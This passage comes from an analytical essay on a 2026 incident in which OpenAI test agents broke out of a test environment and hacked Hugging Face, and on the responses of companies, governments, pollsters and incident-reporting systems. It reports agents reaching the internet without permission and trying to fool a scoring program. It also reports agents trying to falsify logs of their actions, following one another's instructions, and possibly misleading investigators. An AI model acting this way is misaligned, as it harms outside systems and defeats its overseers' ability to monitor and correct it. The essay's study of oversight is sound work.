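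OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused some AI training for two weeks. Its largest planned training runs stayed on hold, while smaller runs and product work continued. The new safeguards would increase the computing needed for parts of training by about 20%. These measures were more convincing than a statement alone because they took time and money.

But OpenAI told reporters that the safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically" (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*). It had also rated another unreleased model, Astra, a "Critical" cybersecurity risk, and its own policy committed it to halt development at that risk level until it had adequate safeguards. OpenAI was therefore partly following a policy it had set before the breach, although it paused only some of its work.

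On 26 August, OpenAI published its full report and called the breach a "warning shot". The same day, two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, published a separate 91-page report. Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought* describes how the second report revived the alarm within hours.

OpenAI had said in July that the models broke into Hugging Face to steal test answers, but the outside researchers found that the agents had already worked out how to get the answers. Most of those that attacked Hugging Face were looking for ways to fool the automatic scoring program, because they wrongly expected it to check how they had reached each answer. Some agents also tried to replace the records of their actions with false ones, mostly without success.

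Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR researchers, wrote that the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". She was judging the agents' behavior, including their cooperation and deception, not estimating the probability of a takeover. Her worry also depends on her expectation that models will soon be much more capable.

The investigation was limited, so what happened may have been better or worse than the report suggests. The researchers had six days, and they relied on one of the models involved in the breach to analyse thousands of pages of records. They said they could not rule out that it had misled them. They also did not examine what the agents did after gaining full control of one of OpenAI's research clusters in mid-July, so outsiders have only OpenAI's short account of that.

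A second pause followed less than a month later. *Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. When OpenAI resumed, it cut off its most advanced training from the live internet entirely.

Unlike in the usual reassurance cycle, alarm rose again after the first reassurance because investigators kept discovering more about the breach. The news came out in instalments over almost six weeks, which probably kept journalists interested for longer than a single complete disclosure on 21 July would have. An organisation that discloses facts as it finds them can look as though it is hiding something, but one that waits until it knows everything leaves customers without information they may need.

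### Four readings of the breach

OpenAI concluded in August that it had to rebuild its safeguards. When it reran the tests with the instructions and controls it uses in ChatGPT, the models' tendency to break into other systems fell more than a hundredfold. This result is somewhat reassuring about released products, but it also means that OpenAI already had much of the protection it needed and had not used it where its models were most dangerous.

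Part of the cause was fairly ordinary: the test included tasks that no OpenAI model had ever solved. These were 198 of the 898 tasks, but they made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed in their messages during the breach. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely as any other to be discussed. OpenAI plans to reward models for recognising an impossible task and stopping. That could prevent many similar incidents, but it would do less to stop agents from following one another's instructions, which OpenAI lists as a separate problem.

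Delangue saw the breach as proof that openness works. He argued that no single company working in secret would solve AI safety, and that every defender needs broad access to AI. For example, when Hugging Face staff asked leading commercial models to analyse the attack, the models' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish defenders from attackers. The staff turned to GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that anyone can download, and finished the analysis in hours rather than the usual days.

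Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* criticizes some people for presenting the incident as an open model defeating the intruder. It says the agents had already achieved all their goals, and GLM-5.2 only helped to explain the attack afterwards. GLM-5.2 did not identify OpenAI's models as the culprits. Hugging Face also has a commercial interest in open models.

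The episode is good evidence that companies should prepare for attacks by having a model they can run on their own computers. It is much weaker evidence that open models make everyone safer, because attackers can download them too, and nobody can withdraw a model once it is public.

Others saw OpenAI's disclosure as advertising. The security researcher Marcus Hutchins called the company's first statement "a PR announcement first and a mea culpa second" in Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*. A week after the disclosure, the law professor Kate Klonick (2026) argued in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out* that OpenAI had described its own failure of control as proof of how powerful its models were, and had then brought its victim into a programme for using those models in defence. She doesn't claim that OpenAI staged the breach.

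Klonick uses the historian Lee Vinsel's term "criti-hype" to describe criticism that accepts an industry's grandest claims about itself. She worries that people who accept OpenAI's version of events will try to regulate an unstoppable machine instead of a company that cut corners. She would prefer mandatory incident reporting, independent audits of testing, security standards for internal tests, and liability for harm to others.

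Her argument fits OpenAI's statement in July better than its report in August. If OpenAI had wanted only to advertise, it would have had little reason to publish a list of missed warnings or admit that its monitors were off. The pause and the investigation also cost money. Forlini reports that the computing for the investigation alone was worth between $4 million and $15 million, though OpenAI may have taken it from an existing research budget. The incident was also risky advertising for a company preparing to go public, because it raised doubts about whether OpenAI could control its products.

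Klonick also goes too far when she says that the models escaped "because someone left the door open". They got out by exploiting previously unknown flaws in a test environment that OpenAI says it had checked. But she is right that the company had turned off safeguards and was not monitoring the tests, and her remedies would be useful whether the escape was due more to the models' skill or to the company's carelessness.

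A fourth group thought there was little to worry about. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* collects arguments from social media that the models had no real intentions, or had merely copied hackers' stories in their training data. Neither argument has much bearing on the danger, because a company has to make the same repairs after a break-in whether or not the intruder had intentions.

Astral Codex Ten criticises a more careful argument, which it attributes to the economist Tyler Cowen, that the modest damage is a reason to think the danger is smaller than people feared. This is partly right, because anyone who had expected the first such escape to be a disaster should lower their estimate of how bad the next will be. But almost nobody had predicted a disaster. People who had thought such an escape very unlikely had more to learn from the fact that it happened than from the limited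 damage, and the next one may involve a more capable model.

It is also unclear whether existing law covers the breach. Hutchins points out that hacking is a crime when someone does it knowingly, and OpenAI may not have known that its models were attacking Hugging Face. Klonick notes that neither company called for new regulation in response.

### What governments did

The fastest proposal came from Congress, where the Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's admission. The bill would require companies to keep the ability to slow or shut down their most powerful AI systems, and would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown. A company that defied an emergency order could be fined $20 million a day.

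The bill might not have applied to the breach that prompted it. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the bill covers systems that companies offer to others, and incidents that occur outside structured testing. The July breach began in a structured test, and OpenAI had never released the main model involved.

Even without those gaps, the bill would probably have changed little in July. It would give a company 15 days to report an incident, and OpenAI made its role public two days after its security alert. A shutdown switch wouldn't have helped either, because OpenAI could stop the tests once it knew there was a problem, but nobody there realised in time that the tests needed stopping.

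| Response | Kind | Status in early December 2026 | Link to the breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter from tech employees asking the government to help slow AI development, July | Symbolic | Nearly 1,400 signatures | Published soon afterwards |
| AI Kill Switch Act, 23 July | Binding if passed | In a House committee | Strong, though it may not cover such a breach |
| FRONTIER Act | Binding if passed | Sponsor has outlined changes but not published new text | Weak, because it grew out of a draft from June |
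| OpenAI's pauses | Voluntary | Second pause over | Partial for the first; a new incident led to the second |
| White House accord, 29 September | Voluntary | First deadline on 31 December | Unclear |
| European Union investigations | Binding | Planned but not opened | Strong |

The letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, is unusual because some of the people asking for help in slowing AI were running the companies that build it. Anthropic's chief executive and OpenAI's chief scientist were among those who signed. The letter did not oblige any company to slow down, but Astral Codex Ten argues that it made a slowdown respectable for policymakers to discuss.

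The FRONTIER Act is less clearly a response to the breach, because its sponsors, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, had published an earlier version in June. It covers risk disclosure, audits and incident reporting, which are closer to Klonick's list than a kill switch is. As introduced, it would also have stopped states from imposing new obligations on AI developers in those areas. In November, Trahan outlined a version that would let states keep stricter laws, but she had not published the text by the end of the month.

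This is roughly what Kingdon's theory predicts. One proposal was ready before the breach, and the other took two days to introduce. Yet neither had become law four and a half months later, so having a proposal ready was not enough. Lieu hopes to pass his bill before the current Congress ends in early January. If he fails, he will have to reintroduce it, but by then he will be the fourth-ranking Democrat in a House his party controls.

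President Trump chose voluntary commitments, signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September (Arnold & Porter, 2026, *What's In A Name?*). Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December (Reuters, 2026, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later, so the auditors may start work before they have standards to check against.

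The accord came ten weeks after OpenAI's admission, but the timing is weak evidence that the breach led to it. By September, AI company leaders were publicly asking for a slowdown, and the midterm elections were approaching. The government had also begun to intervene before the breach, with its June order to Anthropic and a request that led OpenAI to delay releasing GPT-5.6 Sol.

The European response is more clearly linked to the breach and backed by stronger powers. Reuters reported in December that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as that month, after both disclosed that their agents had escaped from tests and hacked other systems. The Next Web reports that since 2 August the Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose AI models up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

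European legislators had passed that law two years earlier, so the Commission did not need a new one. But the law exempts some research, and The Next Web reported in October that some lawyers think the exemption covers this kind of testing. The American bill and the European law may therefore both fail to cover incidents like the July breach, because legislators wrote them mostly with products in mind and the breach happened inside a company before there was any product to regulate.

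### What the polls can measure

Not every poll from before July can be compared directly with one from after it. In February, Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* found that 63% thought so. In late September, the AP-NORC poll that Ortutay and Sanders reported found 64%, which looks like almost no change. But Pew offered "not sure" as an answer, and 16% chose it. Among those who gave Pew an opinion, 75% said "too quickly", so the same two polls could also suggest that worry had fallen by 11 points.

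Differences in question wording can produce large gaps between polls even when no event has occurred between them. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* found in early 2026 that 65% of Americans thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. In March, Quinnipiac University Poll found that 74% thought it was not doing enough. The two polls overlapped by two days. A pollster who had asked the first question before the July breach and the second after it might have reported a nine-point rise in demand for regulation.

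The survival questions are even easier to misuse. In a poll six weeks before the breach, 27% of registered voters thought it likely that AI would make humanity extinct (Jain, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). In mid-September, about two-thirds of Americans saw a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity (The Express Tribune, *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity*, 2026). Two weeks later, Quinnipiac reported that 73% were concerned about the threat to human survival. These polls measured different things, so they don't show that fear nearly tripled. People can be concerned about something they think unlikely, as most homeowners are about fire.

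Surveys can measure change only by repeating a question. The Rutgers survey *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* and the CBS News survey *Will AI harm humans?* provide additional context.

| Poll | Dates in 2026 | Result | Does it measure change across the breach? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | 17–23 February | 63% say AI is advancing too quickly | No |
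| Annenberg Public Policy Center | 17 February–20 March | 42% expect AI to affect the country badly, 17% well | No |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | 19–23 March | 55% expect more harm than good in daily life, 34% more good | Yes, with September |
| Jain | 29 May–3 June | 6% name AI as one of their top two issues | No |
| Rutgers | 5 July–1 August | 30% angry about AI, up from 19% in late 2024 | No, because the breach fell during the survey |
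| CBS News | Published 18 September | Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it | No |
| Labow, for AP-NORC | 24–28 September | 64% say AI is developing too fast | No |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Published 30 September | 53% expect more harm than good in daily life, 34% more good | Yes, with March |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Published 30 September | 73% concerned about a threat to human survival | No |
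| Gallup | May–June and August–September | Share naming technology as the top problem rose from under 0.5% to 1% | Yes |

Quinnipiac's question about daily life is the best measure of change in concern, and the answers hardly changed between March and September. The March poll had a margin of error of 3.3 points. If September's was similar, the results are consistent with anything from a fall of about seven points to a rise of about three. A large increase in worry about AI in daily life is therefore unlikely, but a small one is possible.

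Americans' answers to the same question were already becoming more pessimistic before the breach. The share who expected AI to do more harm than good rose from 44% in April 2025 to 55% in March 2026. Earlier incidents may have contributed, but so may worries about jobs. The share who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 56% to 70% over the same period.

A question about daily life is also a poor way to detect fear of runaway agents, because someone could be shocked by the breach without changing her view of how AI will affect her daily life. The question about human survival would be more useful, but Quinnipiac's March summary did not include it. Its 73% in September is therefore evidence that concern was high, but we can't tell from it whether concern had risen.

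Rutgers' survey, which covers a longer period, found that anger rose from 19% in 2024 to 30%, but the researchers began the latest round 16 days before OpenAI admitted responsibility. Overall confidence in AI stayed at about 46%, while it fell from 56% to 44% among Democrats and rose from 45% to 56% among Republicans. Quinnipiac's steady figures could hide similar shifts.

### Concern without salience

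Measures of salience are scarcer. Gallup's figure at least doubled, but in a poll of 1,000 people that would be a rise from fewer than five people to about ten. The change is too small to tell whether the breach made AI more prominent in people's minds, but the figure is low enough to rule out anything like the alarm about nuclear war in 1959.

In the poll that Jain describes, a quarter of all voters thought that AI was likely to cause human extinction but did not list AI among their two most important issues. That is more than nine in ten of those who thought extinction likely. They might have expected extinction to be far in the future, or doubted that politicians could prevent it. But they held this combination of views before the breach, so reassurance about the breach can't have caused it.

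Votes are another measure of salience, and in November many Americans voted on an issue related to AI, the building of data centres. *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (Political Wire, 2026) reports on 41 local measures in ten states. But opponents of data centres mainly complain about electricity bills, water and pollution, and may have voted against them without having heard of the Hugging Face breach.

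Many people also had little trust in those offering reassurance. In a September Quinnipiac poll, 74% of Americans said they had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. The AP-NORC poll found that 67% disapproved of how President Trump was handling AI, and that about four in ten trusted neither party on the issue. If OpenAI's statements calmed anyone, it was more likely investors, customers or officials than the general public.

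### Whether complacency followed

The clearest case of complacency at OpenAI came before the breach. Between late May and mid-July, part of the company knew that agents were escaping, but the tests continued. OpenAI later judged that some of these warning signs should have led it to act sooner, so the standard for complacency is not in dispute here, unlike in most such claims about AI.

After the breach, OpenAI became more careful, at least for a while. In May, agents had reached the internet without permission and the company carried on. After a similar event in September, when a research model gained limited internet access, it stopped work on its most capable models for 11 days. The new precautions were still inadequate, since they had not prevented the access, but the response was much stronger. However, OpenAI was under intense scrutiny during those two months, ahead of a sale of shares,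 so they are weak evidence that its caution will last.

Americans did not stop worrying about AI after the breach, judging by the one survey question about concern that was repeated. AI was a low priority for most of them before the breach and still was in September. That low priority could be a kind of complacency, given how many say they fear for human survival, but there is no sign that complacency increased.

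It is harder to judge whether politicians lost interest. By early December, four and a half months after the breach, it had led to no new binding American rule, but Congress took about 17 months to pass the Oil Pollution Act after the *Exxon Valdez* spill. The sponsors of both bills were still working on them in November, and European officials were preparing to use powers they already had. This looks more like slow progress than a lapse in attention, although a bill that stayed in committee through 2027 would look more like a lapse.

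Too much else happened in the same months to attribute all of this activity to the breach, or what governments left undone to reassurance. Anthropic and Meta disclosed incidents of their own, leaders of AI companies called for a slowdown, and candidates campaigned over data centres. Astra's "Critical" rating also contributed to OpenAI's first pause, the most expensive response of the summer. Under its own policy, OpenAI would have had to halt some development in August even if its agents had never breached Hugging Face.

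## Ways to keep acting on an incident after the alarm has passed

Every month, American aviation deals with thousands of safety problems that never make the news. Its procedures start when somebody files a report, whether or not the public is alarmed. AI companies and governments have begun to build similar procedures, but many are voluntary, and most of the legal duties apply only after somebody has been harmed.

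### Reports from the people who made the mistake

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountaintop while approaching Dulles Airport, near Washington, killing everyone on board. The crew had misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026), nobody had a system for warning pilots at other airlines.

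The Aviation Safety Reporting System began in April 1976 to fill that gap. Pilots, controllers, mechanics and cabin crew can report anything that worried them, including their own errors. The FAA helps pay for the system, but NASA runs it. AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program* explains that the FAA had recognised people would be reluctant to confess to the agency that could punish them.

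Pilots also get some protection in return, on terms set out in NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*. If a pilot breaks a rule by accident and reports it within ten days, the FAA may still record a violation but will not fine her or suspend her licence. The protection doesn't cover deliberate violations, crimes, accidents or incompetence, or anyone the FAA has found in violation in the previous five years. Two analysts read each report within five working days. When they have finished, they return the part that identifies the pilot and destroy the original.

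NASA can't order anyone to fix a problem, so it sends alerts to people who can. After one alert in 2023, Los Angeles airport agreed to enlarge a painted X and move it closer to the runway edge, so that pilots would not mistake the pavement for part of a taxiway. Since 1976, NASA has received more than 2.3 million aviation safety reports and sent over 8,150 alerts. The reports also contributed to a 1981 rule against unnecessary conversation in the cockpit during critical parts of a flight.

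NASA acknowledges that nobody can know how many crashes the reporting system has prevented. Flying has become far safer since the 1970s, but aircraft, training and air traffic control have also improved. The number of reports is no guide, since it fell by 39% in 2020, when the pandemic had grounded many flights. NASA's *ASRS Database Online* also warns that the agency doesn't verify what people report. The best evidence that airlines learn from near misses is the study by Madsen and colleagues, which found improvement only after near misses with clear signs of danger. The case for the reporting system therefore rests mainly on specific repairs that someone can trace to a report.

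Its success has also made it expensive to run well. NASA received about 400 reports a month at first and now usually receives more than 10,000. In an older article, InvestigateWest reported that about ten part-time experts reviewed every report but fully processed only 20%, and that funding had been flat since 1997. An AI company would have this problem on a much larger scale. It could use AI to sort the reports, as Anthropic did with its 481 million transcripts, but it would then depend on one model to detect another's misbehaviour.

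### Recommendations that stay open

An accident investigation by the National Transportation Safety Board brought United's near miss to light. The board is independent of the FAA and publishes its findings, including criticism of the FAA. It can't force anyone to adopt its recommendations, but the Department of Transportation must answer each one in writing within 90 days, and the board keeps a public record of whether it found the response acceptable. If officials ignore a recommendation, their inaction therefore stays on the public record after news coverage ends.

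Repeating a recommendation can keep a proposal alive for decades without getting it adopted. After a fatal train collision in Connecticut in 1969, the US National Transportation Safety Board began to recommend equipment that stops a train automatically if the driver misses a signal. Congress didn't require it on many lines until 2008, after a collision in California had killed 25 people, and the railways finished installing it at the end of 2020. Much as Kingdon's theory would predict, the board's persistence meant that a remedy was ready when another disaster made politicians want one.

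### Cheaper changes inside an organisation

People have to recognise a near miss before they can report it. In *Organizational Correctives for Improving Recognition of Near-Miss Events* (2016), Dillon, Madsen and colleagues examined whether managers can improve this recognition. They used NASA's records of anomalies on uncrewed missions from 1989 to 2010, according to BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies* (2014). Staff reported more near misses when the organisation emphasised safety more, and also when the project was more important.

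More reports could mean that more things were going wrong, so Dillon and her colleagues also ran laboratory experiments. In these, both kinds of emphasis made people more likely to distinguish a near miss from a success.

Dillon, Tinsley and Rogers (2014), in *Using organizational messages to improve the recognition of near-miss events on projects*, tested accountability in three studies with MBA students and NASA managers and contractors. Subtle prompts that encouraged a sense of accountability, a sense of the project's significance or caution about risk made people examine near misses more critically.

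These measures are inexpensive, and real records and experiments together are better evidence than either alone. But a prompt that works once in an experiment may stop working when staff see it on every form. Madsen told BYU News that managers have to back up what they say, because employees are good at working out what their managers really value.

A recognised warning also has to reach the people who can use it. The OpenAI team that noticed the agents' messages in May 2026 recognised a warning, but it never reached the people who repaired the system in July. Like the airlines in 1974, OpenAI lacked a reliable way to pass such warnings on.

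### What AI companies have to report

By December 2026, the European Union and California required developers of the most powerful AI models to report serious incidents, and a similar New York law was about to take effect.

| | EU AI Act, with its code of practice | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the duty starts | August 2025, with fines possible since August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |
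| Who receives the report | The European Commission's AI Office and sometimes national authorities | The state's Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Deadline | 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Whether near misses count | Mostly not, though the code covers serious security breaches | Only if a model deceives its developer in certain ways | Much as in California |

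The code is voluntary, but a company that signs it can use it to show that it complies with the Act.

Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, criticise the European and Californian laws for mostly requiring companies to report an incident only after it has caused harm. If thieves steal a model's weights, for example, California requires a report only once the theft has led to harm. By then it may be too late, because a stolen model can't be recovered. The developer may also never learn about the harm, since it would happen on somebody else's computers.

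California's exception covers a model that uses deception to get around its developer's controls. This might be the only part of the law that would apply to another incident like the July breach of Hugging Face, in which nobody was injured. But the law also requires the deception to demonstrate a materially greater risk of catastrophe, and lawyers could argue for a long time about whether the agents' attempts to falsify their records did that.

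Other fields have dealt with this by requiring people to report certain events regardless of the damage. Under the World Health Organization's rules, a government must report even a single case of smallpox. Gomez and colleagues propose a similar rule for a few AI events, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon or a developer losing control of a model.

A broader duty to report could make companies less willing to look for incidents. Anthropic found its fourth case of unauthorised access because it kept searching its records. A company that expected bad publicity or a lawsuit for every case might search less carefully. Gomez and colleagues argue that reports should be compulsory because developers can see most dangers first but have the least incentive to report them. This is a good argument, but a regulator can't easily punish a company for failing to report something that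 nobody found.

Aviation keeps acting on incidents after the alarm has passed partly because it protects the people who report them. Giving AI companies the same protection would be risky. Pilots still have a reason to avoid mistakes because they may die in a crash, but a company could use a prompt report to escape liability for harm to other people. Governments could instead protect individual employees who report near misses and leave the company liable for any damage.

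### Testing eight criteria on ten incidents

Gomez and colleagues also wanted to know whether rules for reporting incidents would pick out the right ones. They compared rules from AI, public health, finance and other fields, and reduced 27 features that such rules might use to eight criteria, but they did not test the laws directly. The criteria include whether AI was a cause, how severe the harm was, whether it crossed borders, and whether the event was a near miss that revealed a wider weakness.

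The researchers then applied the criteria in order to ten incidents. They labeled each incident "escalate" if it needed international coordination, "alert" if it was worth sharing information about, and "discard" if it needed no international response. They also changed some details of each incident to see when its label would change.

| Incident | Result | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese espionage campaign using Claude | Escalate | Judged to need immediate escalation |
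| Grok's sexualised images | Escalate | Severe when counted together |
| Exposed database at Moltbook, a social network for AI agents | Alert | Near miss with little actual harm |
| Psychological harm to chatbot users | Escalate | Severe when counted together |
| AI agent that publicly attacked a programmer who had rejected its code | Alert | Wider risk but no severe harm |
| Alleged plot to use the poison ricin | Discard | AI's role unconfirmed |
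| AI used to choose military targets | Discard | Military use outside the scope |
| School shooter whose conversations OpenAI had flagged | Discard | AI judged not to be a cause |
| Russian influence campaigns | Escalate | Linked incidents in several countries |
| Russian propaganda planted in AI training data | Escalate | Linked incidents in several countries |

The criteria worked best when one severe event had a clear beginning and an obvious link to AI. They worked less well for Grok, which produced about 6,700 sexualised images an hour at its peak. A single image might count as only moderate harm, so a rule that assesses each one separately would miss the problem. The criteria instead allow related cases to count together, as European financial regulators already require for computer failures with the same cause.

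It isn't clear that Gomez and colleagues' own rules led to the right answer. They report that neither the Grok images nor the psychological harm reached level 4 in any category of harm, though escalation required level 4. A stricter assessor might have given both incidents a lower classification. It also isn't obvious which condition for immediate escalation the espionage campaign met, since the listed ones are help with weapons of mass destruction, theft of a model's weights and loss of the developer's control. Gomez and colleagues acknowledge that other assessors might judge the incidents differently.

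AI's role comes first in the criteria and near misses come last, so the alleged ricin plot was discarded before it could be assessed as a near miss. The criteria also exclude the school shooting, in which OpenAI's systems had flagged violent conversations and the company allegedly did not tell the authorities, because the AI system might have helped to detect the attack but did not cause it. That exclusion makes sense for a system that tracks harm from AI, but it leaves out a warning that people had and allegedly did not pass on.

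Some harms have no clear beginning. OpenAI has estimated that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or around 500,000 people, show possible signs of a mental health emergency. A rule that treated this as an incident would apply every week and officials would soon ignore it, but if the rule excluded it, they would never hear about the problem. Gomez and colleagues suggest that regulators set a normal range and require a report when the rate moves outside it, as banks do with fraud. An increase from 0.07% to 0.10%, for example, would mean about 200,000 more people a week. But companies would first need to measure the same thing in the same way, and a company that started with a high rate might get a generous limit.

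Ten incidents can reveal faults in a set of rules but are too few to show how often the rules would fail. The researchers also chose incidents that were already prominent or hard to classify. Nobody yet knows how many unimportant reports the criteria would send to officials in an ordinary month, and NASA's experience suggests that the number could determine whether the system is affordable.

### Outsiders inside the companies

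Companies can also let outsiders look for problems. Before 2026, outside evaluators often saw a model only shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such late tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in the model's development. In September, Anthropic and then OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies.

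Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had begun receiving "employee-like access". EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR staff work in Anthropic's offices and have access similar to that of its own risk assessors. Anthropic compares them to the bank examiners who work inside large banks. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can remove certain kinds of sensitive information, and it decides what qualifies.

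METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gave the first results three weeks later. It reported that METR had been free to publish its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping its competitors. This may well be a good reason, since a detailed account of how to speed up AI research could increase the danger METR was assessing. But without that evidence, readers have to trust METR's judgement instead of checking its reasoning.

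METR's access still revealed something outsiders could not have known, which is that Anthropic's public statement was more reassuring than what the company had written privately. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that in the private version the company gave a best estimate just below two and considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. The public statement was defensible, particularly as the company thought its estimate was more likely to be too high than too low.

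OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. METR will look for misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns by trial and error. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers.

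*A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) describes a plan for six people from Apollo to spend four months examining whether models try to undermine the controls on them. Under the publication terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but may not ask for a removal just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

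Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of work, starting in early December, on how well OpenAI tests its models for problems such as deception. Transluce takes no payment and will give its full findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, but it may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The public might therefore learn nothing from Transluce about a model like the unreleased one behind the July breach.

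Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, complained that only two of the four organisations seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such work and that it expects to deepen the arrangements, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). The objection matters because an assessor who saw only the official record of OpenAI's July repair might have missed the warning from May.

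All these arrangements depend on the companies' continued consent. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reported in September that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to a British government institute for testing. Anthropic plans to publish a proposal by 15 December on how governments could support evaluators' funding, access and independence. A legal right of access would do most to make Anthropic's comparison with banking accurate, because banks can't turn their examiners away.

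### Thresholds agreed in advance

People can agree in advance on a threshold for action, so that the response doesn't depend on whether anyone is worried at the time. The council below the leaking dam could decide, in a quiet year, that engineers must lower the water whenever the leak exceeds 50 litres a minute. An engineer who measured 55 could then show the council the measurement without having to frighten it into acting.

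European financial rules use thresholds of this kind. They take into account whether a computer failure affects more than 10% of users or 100,000 clients, lasts more than 24 hours, reaches at least two countries or costs more than €100,000. An AI example is OpenAI's policy on "Critical" risks, which contributed to the company's pause in August.

AI thresholds are harder to write because the important quantities are harder to measure. Suppose a company promises to add safeguards once AI has doubled the speed of its research, and it estimates a speedup of 1.97 times, with a standard error of 0.3. There is then about a 46% chance that it has already passed the threshold. METR was similarly unsure whether Anthropic's July models had crossed the company's early warning threshold. A company that waits for proof will probably act late, so the threshold should also specify what happens when it is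 unclear whether the company has passed it. For instance, it could require the safeguards once the chance that the company has passed it reaches 20%.

People also tend to write thresholds for the danger they have just seen. A rule that stops tests when an agent reaches the internet would have helped in July, but it would not catch a model that misleads its developers without leaving its test environment. A company might also treat everything below the threshold as safe. The commission on Three Mile Island had a similar fear, that nuclear companies would mistake compliance for safety.

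The most serious weakness is that whoever sets a threshold can usually change it. The manager of NASA's booster project, for example, kept waiving the 1985 constraint on shuttle launches. Some changes are reasonable, as when a company discovers that a test measures the wrong thing. California requires large developers to publish significant changes to their safety frameworks within 30 days and give their reasons. This makes a bad excuse easier to spot but doesn't prevent the change.

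A stronger measure would be for a company to commit to tightening thresholds immediately but waiting six months before relaxing them, unless an outside assessor agrees that the original threshold was mistaken. The delay would sometimes hold up a harmless model, but it would also make relaxing a threshold pointless as a response to a rival releasing a better model that week.
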